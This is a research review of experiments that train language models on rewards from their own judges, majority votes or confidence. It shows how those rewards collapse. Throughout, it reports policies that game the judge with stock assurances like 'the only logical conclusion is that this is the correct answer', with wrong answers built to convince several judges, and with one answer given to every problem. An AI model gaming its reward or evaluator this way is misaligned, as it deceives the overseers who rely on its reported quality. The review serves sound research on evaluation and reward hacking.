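Selecting among a few dozen answers optimizes only weakly against a judge. Training optimizes much more strongly, because each update moves the policy toward answers the judge has just approved, and the next batch is sampled from the updated policy. In the experiments below, a judge's verdict on each complete answer is the training reward, and the experimenters track true accuracy with an answer key.

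### From 30% to 90%, and then a collapse

Rentschler and Roberts call their method reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation. In their main experiment, the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes six solutions to a GSM8K problem. The same model then judges each solution, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "Yes". Across six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, although the reward didn't use the correct answers. In otherwise identical runs where the reward came from the answer key, accuracy followed nearly the same curve.

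Some of that rise may have little to do with judging. The scoring program reads only an answer placed in a marked box, so a base model that solves a problem but ignores the format gets no credit. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also notes that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are random, so it uses a random-reward run as a baseline. Rentschler and Roberts report no such baseline. Their comparison shows that the model's verdicts worked about as well as the answer key during this stretch of training, but not how much of the gain either reward caused.

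The choice of policy affected accuracy more than the choice of judge did. Under two of the outside judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma-3, accuracy peaked and began to fall within the normal length of training. When the model judged itself, accuracy levelled off, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, but only after Rentschler and Roberts had extended the run far beyond the plateau.

By then the solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Many repeated the final answer over and over, or contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

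The form of the reward may explain why training succeeded for so long before it collapsed. If a policy is right 93% of the time on equally hard problems, about 65% of its groups of six solutions contain no mistakes. With an answer key, all six solutions in such a group get the same mark, so the group does not change the policy. With the log-probability that the judge assigns to "Yes", the six still get different rewards, and a solution that ends with an assurance may score slightly higher. Once the assurance is common, it can lead the judge to approve wrong solutions too. This explanation fits the timing, but Rentschler and Roberts did not test it.

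### More judges, or a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts tried two remedies. In the first, they added three frozen judges from other model families to the self-judge and averaged the four log-probabilities. One low probability reduces this average considerably. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned stock formulas that most of the judges accepted.

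In the second remedy, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into the judge's prompt for some training questions before asking whether the solution was correct. When they did this for 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable through the long run. When they did it for only 1%, accuracy slipped slightly but did not collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the few known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. Another reason a few may be enough is the size of the reward differences. The rewards are log probabilities, so if a judge without the true answer gives two solutions "Yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, their rewards differ by 0.05. A judge with the true answer might give 0.95 to a right solution and 0.01 to a wrong one, a difference of 4.6. Rentschler and Roberts subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by its standard deviation, so the bigger difference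 produces a bigger update. With these numbers, if 1% of the questions had known answers, they would supply nearly half of the total pressure on the policy. Many versions of group relative policy optimization do divide by the standard deviation, which would remove most of this advantage, so 1% may not be enough for them.

The policy also cannot tell which questions come with a true answer. A stock phrase that raises the reward on most questions therefore risks a heavy penalty on any of them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models that predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, uses a similar safeguard. It warns that such a model can insert self-praise into its predictions to raise a judge's score, so it bases part of the reward on a rule-based check that praise cannot affect.

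### What the judge's question rewards

The wording of the question put to the judge can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the policy the true answer alongside each training problem, then supplied a random wrong answer at test time. Policies learned to justify whatever answer they received, whether they were rewarded by the answer key or for a "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the judge was instead asked whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one, the policy trained on that verdict reached over 80% accuracy despite the misleading answers. The model's own judgment detected a flaw that the answer key missed, because copying the supplied answer always satisfied the key during training.

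A combined reward had a similar effect in reading comprehension. Rentschler and Roberts trained one policy on exact matches with the answer key and another on exact matches plus the model's verdict on whether the passage supported the answer. They tested both on passages that contradict common knowledge, where the correct answer is the one in the passage. The starting model scored 28%, the first policy 62% and the second 70%. On ordinary questions, however, the second policy averaged 57% and the first 62%. Most of that gap came from the DROP dataset, where the second policy was half as accurate as the first. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, and a verdict based on support in the passage may undervalue an answer that the passage never states.

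### Training a policy that has little room to improve

A July 2026 study trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on the same GSM8K problems, and accuracy did not improve. (This is the same study that tested selection of LiveCodeBench programs and compared judges that recompute an answer with judges that commit first.) To keep the policy weak, the experimenter switched off the models' reasoning mode and told them to return only a final answer followed by a trace of their working. If they followed this order, the trace came too late to help them find the answer and could only justify it.

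In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model read each answer with its trace and scored it from 0 to 1, with at least 0.5 counting as acceptance. The experimenter paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question, then used direct preference optimization to make the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The experimenter measured the results on a separate set of 1,319 questions, using an exact check of the final number.

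For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%, averaged over three runs. The judge–truth gap therefore grew from 52 to 74 percentage points, close to the 80 points that an accuracy of 20% allows. Other model sizes ended in much the same place. The next table uses a smaller and slightly easier set of 128 test questions, again averaged over three runs:

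| Qwen3 model, as policy and judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18% | 16% | 79% |
| 4B | 31% | 30% | 91% |
| 8B | 32% | 33% | 95% |
| 14B | 42% | 39% | 92% |

A control experiment formed the pairs from true answers and kept the rest of the training unchanged. Approval did not inflate, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not the training algorithm. Accuracy also stayed flat in the control, so the policy could not have learned to solve more problems from this amount of training, whatever the reward. The experiment therefore cannot show that self-judgment holds back a policy that is able to improve. When the judge's verdicts formed the pairs, two rounds of 128 questions were enough to raise approval without raising accuracy.

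### Wrong answers that convince other judges

A policy trained against one judge might exploit a quirk that only that judge has. To test this, the experimenter gave the policy's answers to judges from two other families, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In 255 cases, all three judges accepted the policy's answer after training but had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. The policy had learned to write answers that were more convincing in general, without ever receiving a score from the other two judges.

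Stronger or stricter judging did little to stop these answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter model wrote after training. A panel that required all three families to agree accepted 55% of wrong answers in its best run and 65% on average. In the best run, its strictest member alone accepted 57%, so requiring unanimity reduced the false acceptance rate by only two percentage points.

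Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%. Replacing the self-judge with a Llama judge during training also left a gap of about 40 points. Rentschler and Roberts's panel failed as well, although it averaged its scores and this one required unanimity.

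### Committing to an answer before judging

Commit-first judging worked where the other defences failed. The false-positive rate was 0.719 for a judge told to recompute the solution and 0.012 for one that had to commit to its own answer first. That answer was right 97% of the time, so the judge could already solve these problems. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved just as much. It accepted right answers eight percentage points more often than wrong ones as an ordinary judge, and 91 points more often when it had to commit first.

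These figures come from judging answers that a policy had written for a different judge. The experiment that used commitment as a training reward was stricter: the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and a program compared the two answers. Over three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. On the same questions, the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% as the policy trained against it. No comparable training experiment has tested a commit-first judge that can see the policy's answer. A policy might learn to write a trace that leads such a judge to the same mistake before the judge commits to an answer.

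Accuracy stayed flat under the blind judge, as it had with true answers. The blind judge works out the answers itself, which it can do only because it reasons at length and the policy is not allowed to. A developer who only wanted correct answers could let the policy reason too. The method is more useful for training a policy to give quickly the answers that the same model reaches through longer reasoning.

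### Runs that stayed clean

When the experimenter repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the outcome depended on chance. The five runs differed only in their random seeds. The table gives results on 256 test questions before and after the first round of training:

| Run | Judge's approval | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 81% | 24% → 23% |
| 2 | 66% → 86% | 24% → 23% |
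| 3 | 65% → 60% | 24% → 23% |
| 4 | 65% → 82% | 24% → 25% |
| 5 | 65% → 64% | 24% → 24% |

In the three runs where approval rose, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Answers also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the other two runs, 12% and 23% of answers hit the limit. A developer without an answer key could have noticed the change in length, though longer answers are not always worse.

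The first batch has only four answers to each of 128 questions, so it may or may not contain enough examples of a convincing style for training to amplify it. This could explain why runs with the same settings had different outcomes. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound, and the two clean runs here might have gone wrong with more training.

The inflation did not occur in three Gemma runs with a blind judge. But the judge was Qwen3-4B, so those runs test an independent solver rather than a self-verifier.

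### Puzzles with a mechanical check

The more encouraging results come from problems where checking an answer takes a short, fixed procedure. In the number puzzle Countdown, the solver must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The solver has to search for an expression that works, but can check any candidate with a few lines of arithmetic.

In 2025, researchers trained models on their own verdicts for Countdown and integration problems, and these models performed about as well as models trained with a formal checker. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek reached the qualifying standard of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The researchers were also able to have a model invent its own practice problems, so that it wrote the questions, answers and verdicts.

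Even with mechanical checks, policies trained with small models as judges soon learned to win approval through deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. GPT-4o resisted these tricks when it was the judge.

He and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 4,000 Countdown problems and tested them on another 1,000. The training reward appears to have been the model's verdict, although their description is ambiguous. They call the verdict the proxy reward used in training and run a separate comparison with true rewards, but they also write that a "ground truth scoring function" computes the reward score. Their results suggest that the verdict was the reward, because agreement between the reward and the truth dropped during training, which could not have happened if the reward had been the truth itself.

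The agreement dipped near step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. He and colleagues attribute the dip to the policy trying to exploit the judge. The true success rate rose throughout, and both models ended with higher accuracy than when the reward was the model's confidence in its own output.

The recovery does not by itself show that the judge improved, because a judge's agreement with the truth also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a judge always accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 30% of the time, 55% of the verdicts agree with the truth. If the policy improves to 55%, agreement rises to about 68%. The steady rise in the true success rate is stronger evidence that the verdicts remained useful.

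The prompts that He and colleagues used also gave the policy little room to persuade the judge. They included the numbers, the target and the proposed expression, but not the reasoning that led to it. One of the two prompts instructed the judge to immediately reject any expression that contained words in place of numbers and operators. It also instructed the judge not to look for its own solution, which is the opposite of commit-first judging. This works here because a puzzle can have many valid solutions, and the judge can check one without knowing any others.

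The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned only with this more detailed prompt. Its instruction-tuned counterpart learned with both prompts, improving from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. He and colleagues conclude that following instructions is the key to successful self-verification. The tuned model also started above the base model's final accuracy, which may partly explain its better results.

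### Why the results differ

In the two sets of GSM8K runs, Rentschler and Roberts's policy rose from about 30% accuracy to above 90%, while the July 2026 policy stayed at about 20%. Starting accuracy alone cannot explain this contrast. A larger difference is that Rentschler and Roberts's policy could write out its working before giving an answer. Better working led to more right answers, and as long as the judge preferred those, training on its verdicts improved the policy. When a policy gives its answer before the working, or without any, it can gain more approval only by sounding more convincing.

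A model's starting accuracy on a given problem still matters. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained a policy with a judge that sees no answer key and whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. Calibrating the judge requires some labelled answers. The policy did as well as one trained on the answer key, and the gap between reward and actual correctness remained stable. On the 1,758 training problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's reward still helped, but less than the answer key did. Where right answers are rare, a judge has fewer of them to reward and more wrong ones to accept by mistake.

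In the two GSM8K cases, approval and accuracy diverged at different stages of training. They diverged within two short rounds in the case where no real improvement was available. Where much improvement was possible, they rose together for a long time, and the damage began only after most of the real gains were complete. A developer who had stopped Rentschler and Roberts's run soon after it passed 90% would have reported a success and seen no sign of the later collapse. Similarly, true success rates in the Countdown runs rose for as long as He and colleagues tracked them, but that does not rule out a later decline.

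A mechanical check should make such a decline less likely, because it leaves the judge fewer decisions that a persuasive answer can influence. In Countdown, the judge sees only a bare expression, so the policy can exploit only the mistakes that an expression can trigger, such as a skipped step in the judge's arithmetic. Rentschler and Roberts's judge read the full solution, so the policy could use any sentence in it to win approval.

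## Experiments in which a model is trained on its own agreement or confidence

A majority vote counts only the final answer of each solution, so a policy can't raise its reward by adding assurances that its answer is correct. It can still raise its reward by giving the same answer more often, even if that answer is wrong.

### One problem, eight answers

Suppose a model solves one maths problem eight times. Four solutions end in 12, two in 15, one in 9 and one in 20. The vote makes 12 the label, and training subtracts the group's average reward of 0.5:

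| Final answer | 12 | 15 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward from the vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward minus the average | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The update makes 12 more probable and the other answers less probable. If 12 is right, an answer key would have given the same rewards. If 15 is right, six of the eight rewards are wrong, because the four 12s receive the full reward and the two 15s receive none. Once all eight solutions agree, every reward equals the average, so the problem no longer changes the policy.

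A softer rule rewards each answer by its share of the vote, here 0.5 for 12 and 0.25 for 15.

### From doubled accuracy to a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote among its own answers. They used three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. At its peak, each run roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on three held-out competition sets. With the MATH and AIME problems, peak accuracy matched that from training on the correct answers.

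On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that true answers eventually gave, and then fell. As accuracy collapsed, the self-reward suddenly jumped and KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The runs included a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small to prevent the collapse. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger general model, also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on MATH too after more than two passes through the data.

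A model that answers 1 to everything earns full reward on every problem, so it maximizes the objective. The convergence theorem for majority voting does not predict this outcome, because it treats each problem separately and predicts that the model will converge on the answer it initially favoured for that problem.

### Five rewards and three ways to fail

He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each reward, tuning the settings separately for each one, and measured accuracy on AIME and AMC competition problems.

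| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty at each token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |

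The last three failures follow from the arithmetic of the rewards. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole solution, so the probability reward favours a model that skips its working. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but rewards the model for adding predictable tokens. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, and the model adds 150 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. The geometric mean of the token probabilities rises from 0.70 to 0.91, although the working is unchanged. He et al. suggest averaging log-probabilities to prevent very short answers, but their trajectory-level reward already averages them, and it produced repetition.

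Training with majority voting again matched or exceeded training on true answers at first, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

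### Training on one problem at a time

To see what training changes, He and colleagues took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 epochs, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the model's answer under greedy decoding. On 22 problems, training strengthened the model's initial preference and did not change whether the answer was correct. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

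In the two successful cases, the highest-scoring sampled solution was usually correct from early in training. As in the theory of sharpening, the model already gave a correct solution a high probability, but greedy decoding did not find it.

Training on a wrong answer could also help with other problems. He and colleagues trained on each of six problems for which the highest-scoring solution was mostly wrong, yet the model's greedy answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. The same two problems had improved when the model trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that training on one problem strengthens the model's general preference for solutions it already finds probable, which helps wherever those solutions are correct.

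Two such favourable problems are weak evidence, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and held more than 40% of the vote. After 100 training steps, none of the majority-vote labels was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. A solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly correct reasoning, and the update reinforces the whole solution. He and colleagues also cite an account in which early gains come from learning the required output format, which the model could learn equally well from wrong majority answers.

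### Which models last longest

The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs on DAPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards had almost stopped matching the true rewards by step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model already trained on worked reasoning, agreement stayed above 80% throughout. The base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

He and colleagues use this variation to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on true answers. They define the *model collapse step* as the point at which fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more. This is plausible because both kinds of training amplify solutions that the model already gives, and a model whose initial preferences are sound has more correct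 solutions to amplify. The collapse step predicted the gains better than the difference between a model's accuracy with 256 attempts and its accuracy with one.

The test also takes little compute. With settings that hastened collapse, the seven runs took 662 steps in total and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training on true answers. Three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues say that the test requires no answer key, but their definition of collapse requires comparing the rewards with the true answers. A jump in the self-reward might mark the collapse instead, if the two coincide in every model.

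Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar dependence on earlier training. With 1,024 training problems, rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every model they tried, and majority voting worked only for the maths-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems before training it on majority votes. Accuracy improved when the fine-tuning examples contained explicit reasoning, but not when they contained only final solutions. Continued pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gain but did not help without the reasoning examples.

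### Correct working, then zero

In one failed run, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on majority votes for science problems. Its accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as the model moved toward giving 0 as its final answer to every problem.

They print two solutions from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed to make a solution of a given concentration, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again gave 0. Both solutions earned full reward because the vote compared only final answers, and all the sampled solutions to each problem ended in 0. The model could still solve these problems, whereas in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model the working had also degenerated into nonsense.

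Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could earn reward from a majority vote by answering 0 to every maths problem. Their alternative reward scores the steps leading to the answer. After each step, they measure which of the sampled final answers the model finds most probable. A solution earns more when its own final answer is the most probable after most steps, and when the last step that favours a different answer comes early. With this reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for training on true answers.

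This reward would penalize a solution whose steps lead toward 68.4 but which ends in 0, if another sample ends in 68.4. If every sample ends in 0, there is no other answer to compare, and every solution gets the highest consistency score. Zhang and colleagues add a separate bonus for improbable steps to keep the samples varied.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps the majority vote but trains the model only on the reasoning tokens before the final answer. It concludes from a theoretical analysis that ordinary majority-vote training must drift toward giving the same answer to every problem, and that this change prevents the drift.

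### Why many problems end in one answer

Collapse depended more on the number of training problems than on how often the model saw each one. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems. Accuracy stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more it fell while the reward rose. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Training never collapsed with 32 problems, even though the model saw each one 600 times, and always collapsed with 512, which it saw fewer than 40 times each.

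They suggest that training on a small set of problems teaches the model isolated facts, while training on a large set changes its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The larger divergence fits their explanation but does not show why the general change should be toward one answer.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. Imagine N problems, each with the same two possible answers, A and B. Half the problems initially favour A and half favour B. The model's preference on problem i is

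zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a bias toward one answer that all problems share, and λ is the strength of the shared part. In a language model, v might be a habit of writing a particular number.

Training on a problem moves v toward the answer that the problem favours, A or B. These moves cancel on average, but sampling noise leaves a slight imbalance. If the imbalance is toward A, undecided problems produce a few more votes for A, which makes the next moves more unbalanced. Problems on which the model is already confident reduce the imbalance, because a small change in v hardly alters their votes. With three votes per problem, the imbalance grows when the probabilities of the two answers lie between 21% and 79%, and shrinks outside that range.

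The outcome depends on whether the problems settle before the imbalance overwhelms them. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, so settling takes longer as N grows, while v receives a push from every step. This gives a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance, and G is larger when the starting model is less certain. In one of Ding's simulations, the model initially gave its preferred answers a probability of 62%, and 80% of those preferences were right. With λ = 0.1, the critical number was about 540. Accuracy stayed near 80% well below that number but fell to 50% well above it, where every problem ended with the same answer. The critical number is close to He and colleagues' threshold, somewhere between 128 and 512, because of the choice of λ, so the similarity does not confirm the theory.

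Ding ran a more direct test with a small neural network that took six digits as input and predicted whether the first three had the larger sum. A version in which any shift common to all inputs cancelled out never collapsed under majority-vote training. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and it became more frequent as the bias grew stronger.

The theory predicted individual outcomes less well. In 71% of cases, simulations based on each network before training correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse, which is no better than predicting collapse every time. One network was so confident at the start that it should have been safe according to the theory, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The connections between problems can change during training, which explains some of the errors. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the mechanism is well supported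 in small systems but remains a hypothesis for large ones.

### Rewards that confirm the model's mistakes

A self-reward can do damage long before the model gives every problem the same answer. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures how far rewards are from the true ones, how closely they follow the policy's own opinion, and whether they tend to be too high or too low. If 15 is the right answer in the eight-solution example, the average error is 0.75 with the vote and 0.47 with the softer rule. If training raises the number of 12s to seven and leaves one 15, the vote's error reaches 1 because every reward is wrong.

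To separate these influences, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems, using true rewards to which they had added chosen kinds of error. More errors slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Tying rewards closely to the policy's own answers helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. In ordinary self-rewarded runs, errors accumulated and shifted toward the more harmful kind, rewarding wrong answers.

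To fix this, Tan and colleagues replace the single policy with several models that train on different problems and pool their solutions. Suppose a second model answers the example problem with 15 five times out of eight and with 12 once. Averaged over the two models, 15 has 44% of the vote and 12 has 31%, so the label changes to 15. The reward then blends the all-or-nothing vote with the softer rule, giving the vote more weight when the models agree. Without a further adjustment for token probabilities, 15 earns 0.68 and 12 earns 0.18. When the models disagree, the method also uses fewer of the solutions that support the majority answer. After training, they merge the models into one, so the final model takes no more compute to run.

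Their method outperformed the best single-model self-reward by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on true answers. If both models most often answered 12, though, pooling their votes would still produce the wrong label.

### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues conclude that rewards from a model's own agreement or confidence lead to inevitable collapse, and that this is a fundamental limitation, not an engineering problem. Their tuning experiments support this for one base model of 1.7 billion parameters on one large set of problems. Elsewhere, including in some of their own runs, collapse did not occur:

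| Setting without collapse | Why it may have been stable |
|---|---|
| At most 128 training problems, including small test sets | The sampled answers soon agree, and the rewards stop changing the policy |
| The easiest third of DAPO | The average self-reward soon settles near 0.9, leaving little to learn from |
| Majority labels from a frozen copy of the starting model | One answer to everything earns reward only where it matches the fixed label |
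| Models with earlier maths or reasoning training | More of their first preferences are right, and fewer problems are undecided |

The first and third settings remove a cause of collapse, so training with them may stay stable however long it lasts. The other two may only delay collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained for three passes on the easy problems and say that longer training could still end in collapse. Their frozen labels gave about the same accuracy as labels from the changing policy, so updating the labels added risk without a clear benefit.

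A collapsed model can recover some variety in its answers. Hwang and Hwang trained a model on majority votes for 64 multiple-choice questions until its answers collapsed, then slowly increased a bonus for exploration, and the model eventually spread its answers out again. In one pair of runs, this took a bonus 0.16 to 0.21 higher than the level at which the model collapsed when the bonus was falling, so collapse is easier to prevent than to undo.

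He and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable also combines two different outcomes. A model that settles on one answer per problem can end up more accurate than it started. It falls to the same answer for every problem only if the problems share a bias and enough of them are undecided to amplify it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that collapse is the usual result when a general model trains for a long time on many problems it finds hard, using labels that change with its own votes.

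A developer can detect some of these failures without an answer key by looking for repetition, very short solutions, identical answers to unrelated problems or a sudden rise in self-reward. But removing the visible symptom may not fix the underlying problem. In Ding's small network, a bonus for using both answers in equal proportion prevented the model from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

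True labels are more reliable, and a few can be enough. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, to decide when to stop training. At that stopping point, accuracy on every other test set was close to its peak. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) instead uses true labels in the training itself, and reports that they substantially reduce collapse when an idealized selection rule directs them toward problems where the majority answer is wrong.

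## Experiments with a judge that changes along with the model

When a judge shares the policy's current weights and its scores rise while the answers get worse, the policy may have found mistakes the judge already made, or training may have damaged the judge. Rentschler and Roberts found only a small difference between live and frozen judges on maths problems. Experiments on image generators found a larger difference and also tracked changes in the judge itself.

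### Finding the judge's mistakes or changing the judge

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied models that generate images and answer questions about them. Such a model can score an image from its internal representation, before producing any pixels. They call it *self-verifier capture* when the model's own score rises while outside scores fall. The outside scores came from three fixed models that predict which images people prefer.

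The experiments used one generator, Scale-RAE, trained with two kinds of reward. The semantic reward measured how strongly the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a picture matched its prompt. The denoising reward measured how well the model could restore a picture after noise had been added, and involved no question about the prompt. Each reward was computed with either the model's current weights or a frozen copy. The updates treated every score as a fixed number, so training never directly rewarded the judge for leniency. A judge that shared the generator's current weights could change only as a side effect of changes to the generator.

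The table gives the change, in percentage points, on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asked for:

| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic reward | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| Denoising reward | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Pictures made after training with the semantic reward still looked normal and varied, but they strayed from their prompts. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. The denoising reward made the pictures less varied but hardly affected how well they matched their prompts, so a model can train on its own score without straying from its prompts in this way.

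With the frozen judge, the loss of 7.6 points must come from mistakes that the judge already made. Chen and Pan also tested whether a shared judge gets worse during training. They collected good and bad pictures for the same prompts before training and had the judges score them again at every checkpoint. The frozen judge scored a good picture above a bad one 81% of the time throughout, while the shared judge's accuracy fell from 81% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Training therefore made the shared judge less accurate, but freezing the judge avoided only about a fifth of the loss on GenEval.

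### A frozen judge falls behind

Freezing the judge has its own drawback, because the policy starts producing pictures that the judge scores less reliably. Chen and Pan compared the frozen judge's ranking of the policy's current pictures with the outside ranking. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. Selection alone would cause some of this decline, because once training has left mostly pictures that the judge scores highly, the remaining differences between its scores carry less information.

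Chen and Pan updated the judge periodically over five rounds of 2,000 training steps. Before each new round, the judge labelled the current policy's pictures, trained on those labels and was then frozen again. Its agreement with the outside scores recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. Training on its own labels could make the judge more familiar with the new pictures but could not show where it was wrong.

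### A locked judge and a few outside checks

In their repair, Chen and Pan let the judge change with the policy for the first 250 steps and then lock it. From then on, scores from the outside models replace the model's own for about one picture in 16.

A controller chooses which pictures to send for outside scoring. It runs a live copy of the judge beside the locked one and picks the pictures that the live judge scores highest relative to the locked judge. It also uses the outside scores to correct the model's scores for unchecked pictures. The locked judge scores several noisy versions of each picture, so a picture has to match its prompt in all of them to score well.

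| Source of the reward | Pictures scored from outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Locked judge only | None | 44.9 | 69.4 |
| Locked judge with simple outside checks | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| Three preference models | All | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| Separate model that checks the prompt | All | 56.0 | 76.8 |

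Both generators still ended up worse than before training when the judge was locked, but better than before training when outside checks were added. When the three preference models scored every picture, the scores they gave rose most, but GenEval scores improved less than with occasional checks. The preference models are also proxies, and training can overoptimize them.

The full method also beat a separate model that checked every picture against its prompt. Part of that lead came from scoring noisy versions, which the separate model did not do. With simple checks and no noisy versions, the locked judge did slightly worse than the separate model. A KL penalty could not replace outside checks. Quality still fell when the penalty was weak enough for the generator to learn, and stronger penalties stopped the learning.

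### A judge that says yes to everything

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found a severe version of the problem in a language model. They trained Cohere's Command R7B on prompts with several requirements, such as a length limit and a word to avoid. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B judged its own response on every item and earned more reward for passing more of them. They measured true quality by the score on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

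Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward from the model's own judge rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge comes to approve almost every item in every response. They give two causes. The judge shares the policy's biases, so it is likely to be most overconfident about the responses that the policy writes most readily. Because the judge and the policy also share weights, training can also raise the reward by making the judge more permissive, without improving the responses.

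A frozen copy of the starting model did neither good nor harm as a judge. After 200 steps, the policy trained on its verdicts scored 73.8%. The starting judge was apparently too weak to teach the policy anything, and the serious damage appeared only when the judge could change. (The run with the shared judge was twice as long, which may account for some of the difference.)

Dash and colleagues stabilize the shared judge in four ways:

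- They train it on *gold examples*, responses for which they know whether each checklist item is satisfied.
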